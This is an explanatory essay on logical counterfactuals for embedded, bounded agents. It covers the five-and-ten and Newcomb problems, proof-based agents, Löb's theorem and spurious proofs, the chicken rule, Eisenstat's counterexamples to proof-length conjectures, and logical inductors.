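# Counterfactuals for bounded agents: how they depend on the reference predictor, and whether logical induction reduces the dependence

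## What does a counterfactual mean for an agent that could compute its own choice?

A counterfactual is a claim about what would happen if something, usually something false, were true, such as "if I had struck this match, it would have lit." An agent relies on such claims when it chooses between two actions, because it compares what would happen if it took each one but takes only one of them. If the agent is a computer program, or anything else whose behaviour follows from fixed rules, those rules already determine which action it takes, so supposing that it takes the other contradicts a mathematical fact.

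Logicians and decision theorists have tried several ways of making sense of the supposition anyway, and the answer tends to depend on what they use to evaluate it. They may use a proof system, a program that predicts as well as it can in a limited time, or a learned set of beliefs such as a logical inductor, which assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences before anyone has proved or refuted them.

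### Agents inside the world they reason about

Most theories of rational choice place the agent outside its environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. The game is a function from button presses to pixels. Alexei can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself. When he wonders what another button would have done, he evaluates the same function at another input, which involves no contradiction. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, is also outside its environment. It weighs every computable environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward, but AIXI itself is uncomputable, so it is not part of any environment it considers.

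Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei with Emmy, an *embedded agent*, who is part of the world she reasons about and tries to improve. Other parts of that world can model or predict her. She has no function that takes her action as an input, because her action is itself a fact about the world. She is also smaller than the world, so she cannot hold an exact model of it, and it may contain copies of her.

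Emmy is also a *bounded agent*, meaning that she has limited computing time and so does not know every consequence of what she knows. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) observes that any real system able to reason about itself has limited memory and speed. A standard Bayesian agent has no such limits. It is logically omniscient, which means it assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, so if it knows its own source code, it knows its own action. A bounded agent can know its source code without knowing the output, much as a person can know two large numbers and the rules of multiplication without knowing the product. This lets it treat its choice as open. But a bounded agent may still work out its choice before it acts, and Demski and Garrabrant warn that giving up logical omniscience does not by itself remove the problem.

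### Supposing something impossible

Soares and Fallenstein (2015) point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that a deterministic program, such as one that outputs 5, selects exactly one action, and that it is unclear what else it "could have" done. "If it had output 10" differs from "if I had struck this match" because logic permits a world in which I strike the match, while the program's text and input fix its output as firmly as 7 and 8 fix their product. No consistent description of the world has that same program, correctly run, giving 10. We can imagine a different program or a machine that malfunctions, but a deliberating agent wants to know what would happen if this very procedure reached the other conclusion. A claim about what would be true if something logically impossible held is called a *logical counterfactual*, or *counterpossible*.

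The usual philosophical account of counterfactuals doesn't help here. Roughly, "if A were so, C would be so" is true when C holds in the possible worlds most like ours in which A holds. If A holds in no possible world, the counterfactual is trivially true for any C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example of Thomas Hobbes, who tried to square the circle, which is impossible. On this account, it is true both that if Hobbes had succeeded he would be a famous mathematician and that if he had succeeded he would have eliminated world hunger. Some philosophers, including David Lewis and Timothy Williamson, accept this result. Williamson holds that the second claim only seems false because people apply a rule of thumb that fails in such cases. Other philosophers add impossible worlds to the theory, but they must then explain which impossible worlds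 are closer to ours.

An agent cannot use the first view to choose between actions, whatever its merits as an account of language, because it attaches every consequence, good and bad, to every action the agent will not take. Ordinary logic has the same effect, because anything follows from a falsehood. Yet people seem able to tell better counterpossibles from worse ones. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein) mentions the open question of whether P = NP, or whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. One can work out how internet cryptography would fail if P equalled NP, and the reasoning would still look sound if someone proved that they differ.

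Even everyday counterfactuals depend somewhat on a standpoint. "If the match were struck, it would light" is true only if one holds fixed the oxygen in the room, and Nelson Goodman showed in 1947 how hard it is to say which facts to hold fixed without assuming other counterfactuals. W. V. Quine observed that if Caesar had been in command in the Korean War, he would have used the atom bomb or catapults, depending on what the speaker has in mind. The problem is harder for a program's output, because supposing a different output means supposing that part of mathematics is false, so one cannot hold all of mathematics fixed.

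### Two problems and two rules

In the *five-and-ten problem*, an agent that cares only about money chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. In the formal version, the agent is a program A and the world is a program U that returns whatever A returns, and each has access to the other's source code. The agent should obviously take the $10, but it is hard to specify a reasoner that reliably does so and also has enough information about itself to predict its own behaviour.

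In *Newcomb's problem*, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb, someone other than the agent predicts the agent's choice. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected the agent to take both. The predictor acts and leaves before the agent chooses. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the predictor has been right 99% of the time.

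The two standard theories disagree about what to do. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) rates an action by expectations conditional on taking it:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) · u(A and S),

where the sum runs over the possible states S of the world and u is the value of the result. Taking one box scores 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both scores 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. EDT therefore recommends the single box.

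*Causal decision theory* (CDT) rates an action by a separate judgement of what the action would cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Decision Theory* describes a version proposed by Robert Stalnaker, which replaces P(S | A) with the probability of the conditional "if I did A, S would obtain". The agent's choice cannot change the prediction, so the opaque box is full with the same probability p whichever choice the agent makes. Taking only the opaque box is worth $1,000,000p and taking both boxes is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000, so CDT recommends taking both.

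EDT and CDT each need something that an embedded agent may lack. EDT divides by the probability of the action, so it is undefined when that probability is zero. Yudkowsky and Soares note that in Newcomb's problem, EDT therefore recommends taking one box unless the agent is already certain that it will take both. CDT needs a causal model in which the agent's action is a separate variable that can be set after cutting its links to its causes. Soares and Fallenstein object that an accurate enough description of a machine contains transistors but no such variable, so someone has to decide where "the action" begins.

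### One program, two predictors

Suppose program A runs for a long time and then outputs 5 or 10, and program U pays out that many dollars. In fact, A outputs 5. Two predictors have the full text of both programs.

The first has had time to read U but none to run A. It gives each output probability one half. Because it has seen that U pays whatever A returns, it puts all the probability of "A = 10" on cases in which U pays $10:

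P(U = 10 | A = 10) = P(U = 10 and A = 10) / P(A = 10) = (1/2) / (1/2) = 1.

The first predictor's expectation given the output 10 is $10, which is the sensible answer. The second predictor has run A and found that it outputs 5. It therefore assigns "A = 10" probability zero, so the same formula gives 0/0 and the expectation is undefined. Neither predictor has made an error, and they differ only in how much computing they have done.

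This report uses *reference predictor*, which is not an established term, to mean the proof system, program or set of beliefs relative to which one evaluates a counterfactual. The reference predictor supplies the agent's own conditionals, and it need not be the person who fills the boxes in Newcomb's problem.

The reference predictor determines which actions count as open. A has two options relative to the first predictor and one relative to the second, though A itself is the same in both cases. An agent that reasons about its own program can even move from the first predictor's position to the second's while deliberating, and lose an option by learning its choice too early.

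An obvious remedy is to forbid certainty. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) requires the observer to give every possible decision a positive probability, because the person deciding may change slightly between the inspection and the decision. This is reasonable for a person, and also for a physical computer, which might break. It guarantees a number for every action, but the number may still be a poor one, because what follows from an action also depends on the predictor.

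A third predictor has run A and seen it output 5, but leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance that a hardware fault changes the output to 10. If it also expects a faulty machine to forfeit the payment, its expectation given 10 is $0. This conditional expectation is well defined, but an agent that relied on it would prefer the $5. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent like this, which is confident that it always takes the left path and thinks only damage from a cosmic ray could send it right, so it associates the right path with being insane. If it keeps left because of that association, its reasoning is wrong, even if its probabilities are coherent. Soares and Fallenstein add that such an agent, supposing that it takes the better action, would pay a lot to have itself reset. These problems arise because the conditional describes the circumstances in which the agent would be likely to take the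 action, and those may be no evidence of what the action is worth.

The reference predictor also determines which other facts vary with the choice. Suppose a program B on a distant machine computes the same function as A but is written in another language. On the supposition that A outputs 10, a predictor that has recognised the equivalence gives "B = 10" probability 1, while one that hasn't may treat the programs as unrelated and leave the probability at one half. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the recognised case to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, where anyone who sees one return 7336 for 6288 + 1048 can be fairly sure what the other returns for the same sum. But recognising the equivalence takes work, and Soares and Fallenstein ask how a reasoner is supposed to do it when the second program is obfuscated.

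The answer to this question can change what an agent does. Let A and its twin B play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. If B's choice always matches A's, A gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. CDT holds B's choice fixed because A's choice doesn't cause it. If B cooperates with probability p, A's expected payoff is then 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting, so a CDT agent defects. Many decision theorists think this is the right choice. Soares and Fallenstein reply that CDT is relying on a logically impossible outcome, in which one program cooperates while its twin defects. EDT lets B's choice vary with A's to the extent that the agent's beliefs connect them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) applies this to a learning agent by revising Hutter's theory so that the agent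 predicts its own actions as well as its observations. The agent then treats its own action as evidence about other agents, as EDT does.

### What arithmetic can prove about itself

A proof system can also serve as the reference predictor. Instead of assigning a probability to "if A outputs 10, then U pays $10," the system either proves it or doesn't. The usual choice is *Peano arithmetic* (PA), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* describes as the standard first-order system of arithmetic. PA has a few axioms about zero, the successor of a number, addition and multiplication, and an induction scheme: if something is true of 0, and is true of n + 1 whenever it is true of n, then it is true of every number. Numbers can encode programs, formulas and proofs, so PA can express claims about what a program outputs and about what PA itself proves.

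Given enough time, PA can determine A's output, as the predictor that has run A can. It proves that A outputs 5, and hence that A does not output 10. Since anything follows from a falsehood, PA also proves, for every amount, that if A outputs 10 then U pays that amount, whereas the probability calculation gave no answer. An agent that consults PA must therefore decide before it has proved what it will decide, and two theorems constrain what it can prove before then.

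By *Gödel's second incompleteness theorem*, no consistent system that contains enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so a proof that PA leaves even one sentence unproved would also prove that PA is consistent. Therefore, if PA is consistent, it cannot prove that any particular sentence is unprovable in PA, so an agent that reasons only within PA can never establish that PA won't rule out a given option.

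*Löb's theorem* concerns the trust that PA can place in its own proofs. Write □X for "PA proves X." One might expect PA to prove □X → X for every sentence X, since PA's theorems are true. The theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Provability Logic* derives in full, is that PA proves □X → X only when it already proves X. PA also proves a formal version of this:

□(□X → X) → □X.

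When X is a contradiction, Löb's theorem reduces to Gödel's second theorem. For most sentences, Löb's theorem is a limitation, because it means PA can't prove □X → X without also proving X. But an agent that acts on what it proves can make a sentence about itself true by finding a proof of it. PA can then prove □X → X for that sentence, so by Löb's theorem it also proves X, even when X is the claim that taking the $10 would bring nothing.

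## How does the proof system decide what follows from an action not taken?

A *proof-based agent* is a program A that has the source code of the world program U and of itself, and searches for proofs in PA of sentences such as "if A outputs 10, then U pays $10." Once it has found a payoff for each action, it takes the action with the highest one. The "if" is only ordinary logical implication, written A = a → U = u, so the sentence is true whenever A outputs something other than a.

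These agents grew out of *updateless decision theory* (UDT), in which an agent asks what would follow if its decision algorithm gave a certain output, wherever in the world that algorithm runs. Proof search suits this question because, as Soares and Fallenstein point out, nobody has to tell the agent where its copies are; any proof about the world program takes account of them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma against its twin, PA proves that the twin cooperates if A cooperates and defects if A defects, so A cooperates. This still works if the twin is written in another language, as long as PA proves the two programs equivalent.

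The difficulty is that PA may also prove that the agent will not take a particular action, and then PA proves, for every payoff, that taking the action implies that payoff.

### How a valid proof leads to the $5

Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent for the five-and-ten problem that spends a long time looking for a proof of some sentence of the form

(A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y),

where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10. If it finds one with x greater than y, it outputs 5. Otherwise it outputs 10. Since U pays whatever A outputs, one would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the $10. In fact, if the search lasts long enough, the agent always takes the $5.

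To see why, let P be the sentence "if A outputs 5, U pays $5, and if A outputs 10, U pays $0."

1. Suppose PA proves P. Then the agent finds a proof with x greater than y, and outputs 5.
2. U therefore pays $5, which makes the first half of P true.
3. A does not output 10, so the second half of P is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
4. So if PA proves P, then P is true. This argument only involves reading the two programs, so PA can carry it out, and PA proves □P → P.
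5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. The claim it yields about the $10 is a *spurious counterfactual*, which misstates what an untaken action would bring and can keep the agent from taking it. The proof contains no logical error. "If A outputs 10, U pays $0" is true of a program that outputs 5, but it doesn't correctly tell the agent what would happen if it took the $10. Further thought doesn't help, because the agent's own choice makes the sentence true.

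This agent treats the two actions differently, taking the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 by default. An agent that treated them alike would search for any proof about either action's payoff, starting with the shortest. It would take the $10, because PA can prove the correct payoffs from the definition of U in a few lines. But that depends on the payoffs being easy to derive from U. Vladimir Slepnev's post *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) describes an agent that receives a proof from a separate search program and checks it before acting. If the program searches for a proof that the $5 is the best available payoff, Löb's theorem ensures that it finds one. The agent verifies the proof and takes the $5.

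Slepnev then adds a long computation to the part of U that pays $10. A non-spurious proof must cover the whole computation, so it gets longer. The spurious proof doesn't involve that part of U and stays about the same length, so an agent that prefers short proofs may well find it first. If the long computation ended in a payment of $0 instead, the same agent might correctly take the $5, but only by luck.

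### Search order and the chicken rule

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows how the search order determines the outcome when the agent knows that order. The agent has a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device it can use to find out immediately whether PA proves a given sentence, so time limits don't matter. For each action, the agent goes down a list of possible payoffs and records the first one that PA proves follows from the action.

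The agent always records either an action's true payoff or the payoff at the top of the list. If it records a payoff other than the true one, PA proves that the action brings two different payoffs, because U is simple enough that PA also proves the true one. PA therefore proves that the agent doesn't take the action. It follows that PA also proves that the action brings every other payoff on the list, including the top one, where the agent would have stopped.

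The agent's choice therefore depends on which payoffs it tries first. If it tries $0 first for the $10 bill and $5 first for the $5 bill, it takes the $5 bill. If it tries the highest possible payoff first for every action, it takes the best action. Benson-Tilsen proves that no other order guarantees this for an agent that knows only its actions and the possible payoffs.

Starting with the highest payoff works because, if PA proved that the agent does not take some action, it would also prove that this action brings the highest payoff. The agent would then either take that action, which contradicts the proof, or take another one that PA links to the highest payoff and that really brings it. So a rejected action can mislead the agent only when the agent gets the highest payoff anyway.

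Vladimir Nesov had already found a blunter way to get this effect, now called the *chicken rule*, because the agent "plays chicken" with the universe. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, wrote the agent out in full:

1. If PA proves that A does not output a, for some action a, output a.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a payoff u such that PA proves A = a → U = u.
3. Output the action with the highest payoff found.

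If the agent ever acted on the first instruction, PA would have proved a falsehood. PA proves only truths, so this never happens, and so PA can't rule out any of the agent's actions. It also can't prove which action the agent takes, since that would rule out the others.

Slepnev tries the agent A on Newcomb's problem, with a world program U that runs A once to fill the boxes and once to pay out. PA proves from the text of U alone that taking one box pays $1,000,000 and that taking both pays $1,000. It cannot also prove that taking one box pays a different amount, such as $42, because the two payoffs together would prove that the agent doesn't take one box. So the agent compares the correct payoffs and takes one box.

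The chicken rule ensures that PA does not refute A = a for any action a. Adding A = a to PA as an axiom therefore creates no contradiction, and the agent's counterfactuals are the theorems of the enlarged system. Slepnev accordingly calls the agent's choice optimal relative to its formal system. The agent has options because PA cannot prove what it will do. A system strong enough to prove the choice would again prove that each rejected action leads to every payoff.

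Benson-Tilsen is uneasy about the chicken rule because the agent deliberately sabotages its knowledge of itself, and it isn't clear that an agent able to rewrite its own program would keep the rule. The chicken rule and highest-first search also protect only an agent's own decisions. Soares and Fallenstein use the highest-first procedure to find the best action for a different program, which always outputs Low, when High is worth 3, Med 2 and Low 1. PA proves that this program never outputs Med, and therefore that it would get 3 if it did. If the procedure considers Med before High, it picks Med.

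Even for the agent's own decisions, a supposition that PA can't refute may not be the intended one. Benja Fallenstein found a case in which action 2 yields 5, and action 1 yields 0 if PA proves that the agent doesn't take it and 10 otherwise. If the agent takes action 1, PA can't have proved that it doesn't, so action 1 should yield 10. Yet for an agent with the chicken rule, PA proves that action 1 yields 0.

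The proof again uses Löb's theorem. Suppose PA proves that action 1 pays 0, and suppose the agent takes action 1. If the chicken rule made it do so, then PA proves that it does not take action 1. If it took action 1 for the payoff, then it found a proof that action 1 pays at least 5. Combined with the supposed proof that action 1 pays 0, this also gives a proof that it does not take action 1. In both cases action 1 pays 0. So a proof that action 1 pays 0 would make it true, and by Löb's theorem PA has such a proof. The agent therefore settles for 5. Within PA, the agent takes action 1 only if the chicken rule is triggered, so the payoff PA assigns to action 1 is the payoff in that strange situation.

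### An action that seems to break arithmetic

Sam Eisenstat found a simpler example that works without a chicken rule. The programs in Eisenstat's *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* are short:

- U pays 5 if A outputs 2. If A outputs 1, U pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not.
- A outputs 1 if PA proves A = 1 → U = 10. Otherwise it outputs 2.

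Nearly everyone believes that PA is consistent, and so would say that action 1 would pay 10. PA cannot prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, so it's not surprising that the agent fails to find the proof it is searching for and takes the 5. But PA also proves that action 1 pays 0, which is surprising.

Let X be the claim that A outputs 1 and U does not return 0. We assume X and reason inside PA.

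1. PA is consistent, because otherwise action 1 would have paid 0.
2. A outputs 1 only if its search succeeds, so PA proves A = 1 → U = 10.
3. PA can check a successful search, so it also proves A = 1, and therefore U = 10.
4. If PA proved A = 1 → U = 0 as well, it would prove U = 0 and contradict itself. Since PA is consistent, it does not prove A = 1 → U = 0.
5. A = 1 → U = 0 says exactly that X is false. So PA does not refute X, which means that PA with X as an extra axiom is consistent.

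PA + X has now proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem only an inconsistent system can do that, so PA + X is inconsistent. PA alone therefore refutes X, which means it proves A = 1 → U = 0.

PA doesn't prove that action 1 yields something other than 0. Since PA cannot prove its own consistency, adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" creates no contradiction. In the resulting system every proof search succeeds, so the agent A takes action 1 and gets 0. So PA proves A outputs 1 exactly when PA is inconsistent.

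Eisenstat traces the problem to the step that infers from the agent's output that its search succeeded. The search causes the action, so this step reasons backwards from an effect to its cause. The inference is logically valid, but an agent asking what would happen if it took action 1 isn't asking what must have led it to do so. Eisenstat concludes that logic still lacks a good counterpart to the cut that CDT makes between an action and its causes. The same pattern of reasoning appears in the Troll Bridge thought experiment, which also has a version for agents that use probabilities.

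### Asking a stronger system

Adding the axiom Con(PA), which states that PA is consistent, gives a stronger system. This system proves in a line or two, from the definition of U, that action 1 yields 10. It also still proves that action 1 yields 0, because adding axioms never removes theorems. Since U cannot yield both 10 and 0, the stronger system proves that the agent does not take action 1. It therefore proves both the right and the wrong answer about action 1, whereas PA gives only the wrong one.

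The agent still searches for proofs in PA, and only the system in which someone else reasons about it has changed. An agent that itself searched in PA + Con(PA) would find the short proof that action 1 yields 10, take action 1 and receive 10. But making the payoff depend on the consistency of PA + Con(PA) would recreate the problem for that agent.

Eisenstat first presented a version of the example after a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) workshop on decision theory, where participants had discussed whether counterfactuals should be defined relative to a state of knowledge. The example seems to support defining them that way. We are confident that PA is consistent whatever the agent does, so for us action 1 would bring 10. Someone who reasons only in PA doesn't know this, so for them action 1 would bring 0. On this view, the difference between the two answers needs no further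 explanation.

Eisenstat was not convinced. Limited knowledge excuses a missing answer more easily than a definite wrong one, and if PA merely lacked information, it should leave the payoff of action 1 open. Instead it gives a payoff of 0 by tying the agent's choice to the consistency of arithmetic, as if the agent could make arithmetic inconsistent by choosing action 1. The example includes no such mechanism.

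The implication A = 1 → U = 0, which PA proves, is true of an agent that takes action 2, but that doesn't establish that U would be 0 if the agent took action 1. To evaluate that counterfactual, we need a way to tell which of the true implications PA proves we can rely on.

### Shorter proofs as a sign of better counterfactuals

At the workshop, Scott Garrabrant conjectured that if the shortest proof of φ → ψ is much shorter than the shortest proof of φ → ¬ψ, then ψ is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of φ. Eisenstat's example was a reply to this conjecture.

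The idea is that if φ is false, a strong enough proof system will eventually prove that φ implies every statement, but the proofs that go through a refutation of φ should be longer. Take 3SAT, the problem of satisfying many small logical constraints at once. Textbooks prove in a few pages that if 3SAT is quick to solve, then P = NP. If P and NP in fact differ, and someone proves it, then "if 3SAT is quick to solve, P and NP differ" will also be a theorem, but its proof will contain the solution to one of the hardest open problems in mathematics. The difference in length matches the intuition that only P = NP would really follow. Most of the participants at first thought the conjecture must be false, and they began to call it the "Trolljecture" after failing for a while to find a counterexample.

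Garrabrant deliberately left three things undefined, including "legitimate counterfactual consequence" and "much shorter". People have to judge by intuition whether a counterfactual consequence is legitimate, since a definition would already solve much of the problem. "Much shorter" could be defined by requiring the length of the longer proof to exceed some computable function of the length of the shorter one, but then a single pair of sentences could no longer refute the conjecture. Garrabrant therefore suggested reading it as "half as long" for now.

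The last is the proof system used to measure proof length. Garrabrant wanted to exclude counterexamples in which φ → ¬ψ has no proof in PA but has a very short one in a stronger system, and people reject ψ because of that short proof. The conjecture also gives only a sufficient condition, which does not cover cases where the two proofs are of similar length.

If proof length is measured in PA, Eisenstat's example refutes the conjecture. PA proves "If A outputs 1, U pays 0" but not its opposite, so the conjecture makes 0 the legitimate consequence of action 1. Comparing against a proof that doesn't exist may seem unfair, so Eisenstat gives a second version in which A only looks for proofs up to some length n. The argument that action 1 pays 0 still works, and its length grows only like log n, roughly the space needed to write n down. PA can now also prove that action 1 pays 10, because computing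 A's output shows that it is 2, and anything follows from the false assumption that A outputs 1.

This proof must be longer than n. If a proof within the limit existed, the agent would find it and take action 1, and PA would be inconsistent because it also proves that action 1 yields 0. So both conditionals are theorems, and when n is large the wrong one has a much shorter proof.

Even so, the example comes close to what Garrabrant wanted to exclude. We think action 1 would pay 10 because we believe PA is consistent, and in PA + Con(PA) the proof that it pays 10 is very short. So whether the conjecture fails here depends on which proof system one uses to measure proof length.

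### A revived conjecture and a second refutation

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* describes a new version, from a later MIRI workshop, that puts the stronger system to use. For a set of axioms S, let d_S(φ) be the length of the shortest proof of φ from S, or infinity if there is none. The valuation of φ is then

ν_S(φ) = d_S(¬φ) / (d_S(¬φ) + d_S(φ)).

If the shortest proof of φ has 100 symbols and the shortest proof of ¬φ has 9,900, φ gets 9,900/10,000 = 0.99. If S is consistent, it proves at most one of the two, so the valuation is 1 or 0, or undefined if it proves neither. If S is inconsistent, it proves both, and the valuation depends on the lengths of their shortest proofs. This makes the valuation usable for counterpossibles, because one can put the false supposition among the axioms of S together with whatever one wants to hold fixed.

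For Eisenstat's example, let S consist of PA, Con(PA) and A = 1. These axioms are inconsistent, but the contradiction takes some work to find. U = 10 follows immediately from the text of U, while the proof of U = 0 is much longer because it has to go through the second incompleteness theorem. So U = 10 gets a valuation near 1 and U = 0 gets one near 0, which matches intuition, unless there is a shortcut that nobody has noticed.

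The revived conjecture generalises this to agents and worlds whose behaviour depends only on what PA and its extensions prove about them. It uses a sequence of proof systems, each of which adds the axiom that the previous one is consistent. Systems far enough along the sequence prove what the agent and the world do. The conjecture is that, from some point in the sequence on, the correct counterfactuals are the ones with a high valuation.

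The valuation is not a probability. Suppose the shortest contradiction from S has length N, φ has a proof of length N/2, and an unrelated sentence θ has a proof of length N/3. By the post's estimate, φ gets about 2/3, "φ and θ" gets about 6/11, and "φ but not θ" gets at least 1/4. The last two exclude each other and together make up φ, so if these were probabilities they would add up to 2/3, but they add up to at least about 0.80. When S is inconsistent, the valuation also never reaches 0 or 1, and it stays further from them the shorter the contradiction is. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* suggests that this may be desirable. A mathematician can say a lot about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, because its proof is so long, but hardly anything about what would follow if 1 + 1 were 3.

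Eisenstat then found another counterexample. It applies to a variant of the revived conjecture that adds soundness to PA (the principle that whatever PA proves is true) instead of consistency. According to the post, however, its own version fails too.

Take a mathematical statement X that has nothing to do with the agent and that is very hard to settle, so that neither X nor its negation has a proof shorter than some length L, even with the help of soundness. It might be a claim about a very distant digit of pi. The programs are:

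- U pays 5 if A outputs b. If A outputs a, U pays 10 if X is true and 0 if X is false.
- A outputs a if PA has a proof shorter than L that A = a → U = 10. Otherwise it outputs b.

A outputs b, since a short proof that action a pays 10 would lead to a short proof of X. Yet adding the axiom A = a to PA with soundness gives a proof, only a few lines long, that U pays 10. If A outputs a, its search succeeded, so PA proves A = a → U = 10, and by soundness that sentence is true. This proof doesn't involve X, so it works even when X is false. A proof that U pays 0 would also have to prove that X is false, and there should be no short way to do that. The valuation therefore favours 10 whether X is true or not, although the natural view is that action a would pay 10 or 0 depending on X. Favouring 10 in both cases would imply that a distant digit of pi takes whatever value the agent's choice requires.

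As in the earlier example, the reasoning goes from the action back to the mathematics that would have produced it. A reply under the post defends the result on this basis, arguing that if the agent takes action a only when it has a short proof that a yields 10, then supposing that it takes a should perhaps include supposing that the proof exists.

The reply also considers preventing backward reasoning by replacing every copy of the agent's program in U with the action and then running U. This gives the right answer in Eisenstat's example, but it misses programs that rely on the same mathematical facts without being copies. Handling those programs seems to require a little reasoning from the action back to the mathematics. An agent needs to be able to reason that way about its twin but not about the digits of pi, and proof length doesn't separate the two cases.

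### Why the length of a proof depends on the system

Even without the counterexamples, the conjectures would have another difficulty, because the length of a proof depends on the proof system. In 1936 Kurt Gödel showed that a stronger system can shorten some proofs by more than any computable amount. One sentence with a much shorter proof in a stronger system is "PA has no proof of this sentence shorter than a googolplex symbols," where a googolplex is 10^(10^100).

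If PA had a proof of the sentence shorter than a googolplex symbols, PA could check that proof and would then prove both the sentence and its negation. Since PA is consistent, the sentence is true. PA can also prove it by checking that no string shorter than a googolplex symbols is a proof of it, but that takes at least a googolplex symbols. In PA + Con(PA), the consistency argument above is a proof that fits in a paragraph.

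The same thing happens with less contrived sentences. Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, considers the claim that no proof of a contradiction in a system T has n or fewer symbols. T can prove this for each n, but Harvey Friedman showed that the length of the proof must grow at least as fast as some fixed positive power of n. A system that proves T consistent can substitute n into that general result, so its proofs grow only like log n. Pudlák thinks that in a system sufficiently weaker than T the proofs grow faster than any polynomial in n, but proving this would also prove that P and NP differ.

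Two people who compare proof lengths in different systems may disagree about which counterfactual is legitimate, even if neither has made a mistake. In Eisenstat's first example, the comparison favors "U pays 0" in PA, because its rival has no proof there, but favors "U pays 10" in PA + Con(PA).

Systems that prove the same theorems can also disagree. A commenter on *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* points out that mathematicians add useful theorems to their axioms so that they don't have to prove them again. Someone who has done this with the second incompleteness theorem will find the proof that action 1 yields 0 much sooner, and may then no longer give 10 a high valuation, even though the agent, the world and the set of provable sentences are unchanged. Slepnev had made a similar point in 2011, when a reader proposed dismissing a conditional as silly if its shortest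 proof refutes its "if" part. Slepnev replied that one could tweak the formal system to make some proofs longer than others, so that any such criterion would run into the problems that Löb's theorem causes.

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* gives a historical example of reasoning that the shortest proof fails to capture. Before Bertrand Russell found his paradox, mathematicians reasoned sensibly with naive set theory, even though its axioms lead to a contradiction in a few lines, because they had not noticed the contradiction. The comment about adding theorems suggests measuring distance by how long a particular search procedure takes to reach a sentence, instead of by the length of its shortest proof. Naive set theory would then count as coherent for the people who used it, since they were slow to find the contradiction. The counterfactual would depend on what a particular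 reasoner has worked out so far and in what order, as well as on the axioms. A later post, *Counterfactual Induction*, combines proof length with a variant of logical induction.

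## What does a logical inductor leave open about actions the agent never takes?

An agent with little time often has to rely on estimates instead of proofs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that produces such estimates and works like a betting market. Each day it sets prices between 0 and 1 for logical sentences, which serve as their probabilities. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if false. *Traders*, which are efficient programs, buy and sell shares at these prices. A growing list of proved or observed sentences, the *deductive process*, settles their bets. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A *logical inductor* is a sequence of prices that no trader can exploit.

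The criterion is demanding. For example, if an efficient program can list a series of provable sentences, their prices must approach 1, even if the proofs take far longer to find than the sentences take to write down. But many different sequences of prices meet the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues construct one by going through a list of all the traders, giving earlier ones more influence, and setting each day's prices so that the traders together gain almost nothing. The list can be in any order. The algorithm is much too slow to run, so the examples below concern what the definition permits.

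### Taking the $5 forever

Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, gives a logical inductor to an agent that faces the five-and-ten problem over and over. On round n the agent outputs A_n, which is 5 or 10, and its utility is U_n = A_n/10, so the 5 is worth 0.5 and the 10 is worth 1. The agent compares two conditional expectations, which it computes from that round's prices:

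A_n = 5 if E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) > E_n(U_n | A_n = 10), and A_n = 10 otherwise.

Garrabrant shows that the agent settles on the 5 with some logical inductors, so we cannot prove, as we would like to, that it learns to take the 10 with every logical inductor.

The construction uses *conditional contracts*, which are bets on one sentence given another. Such a bet is void, with no gain or loss, if the condition turns out false. A trader can assemble one from ordinary shares. If the current price of "U_n = 1" given "A_n = 10" is p, a trader who wants to bet against it sells one share in "A_n = 10 and U_n = 1" and buys p shares in "A_n = 10". Since p is the price of the first share divided by the price of the second, the two trades cost nothing overall. If the agent takes the 5, both sentences are false and the shares are worthless. If the agent takes the 10 and gets 1, the trader receives p and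 owes 1, so it loses 1 − p.

Suppose one trader starts with most of the wealth in the market and spends it on conditional contracts that hold the value of the 5 near 0.5 and the value of the 10 near 0. The agent compares 0.5 with 0 and takes the 5. The trader loses nothing on its bets about the 5, because they are accurate, or on its bets about the 10, because the market cancels them. It keeps its wealth and can place the same bets on the next round. Another trader might bet that the 10 would bring 1, but the market cancels those bets too, so this trader never earns enough to outbid the first. Garrabrant assumes that the deductive process reveals A_n and U_n in time for the next round. If the process is slower, the same strategy works on a sparser sequence of rounds for which the process is fast enough.

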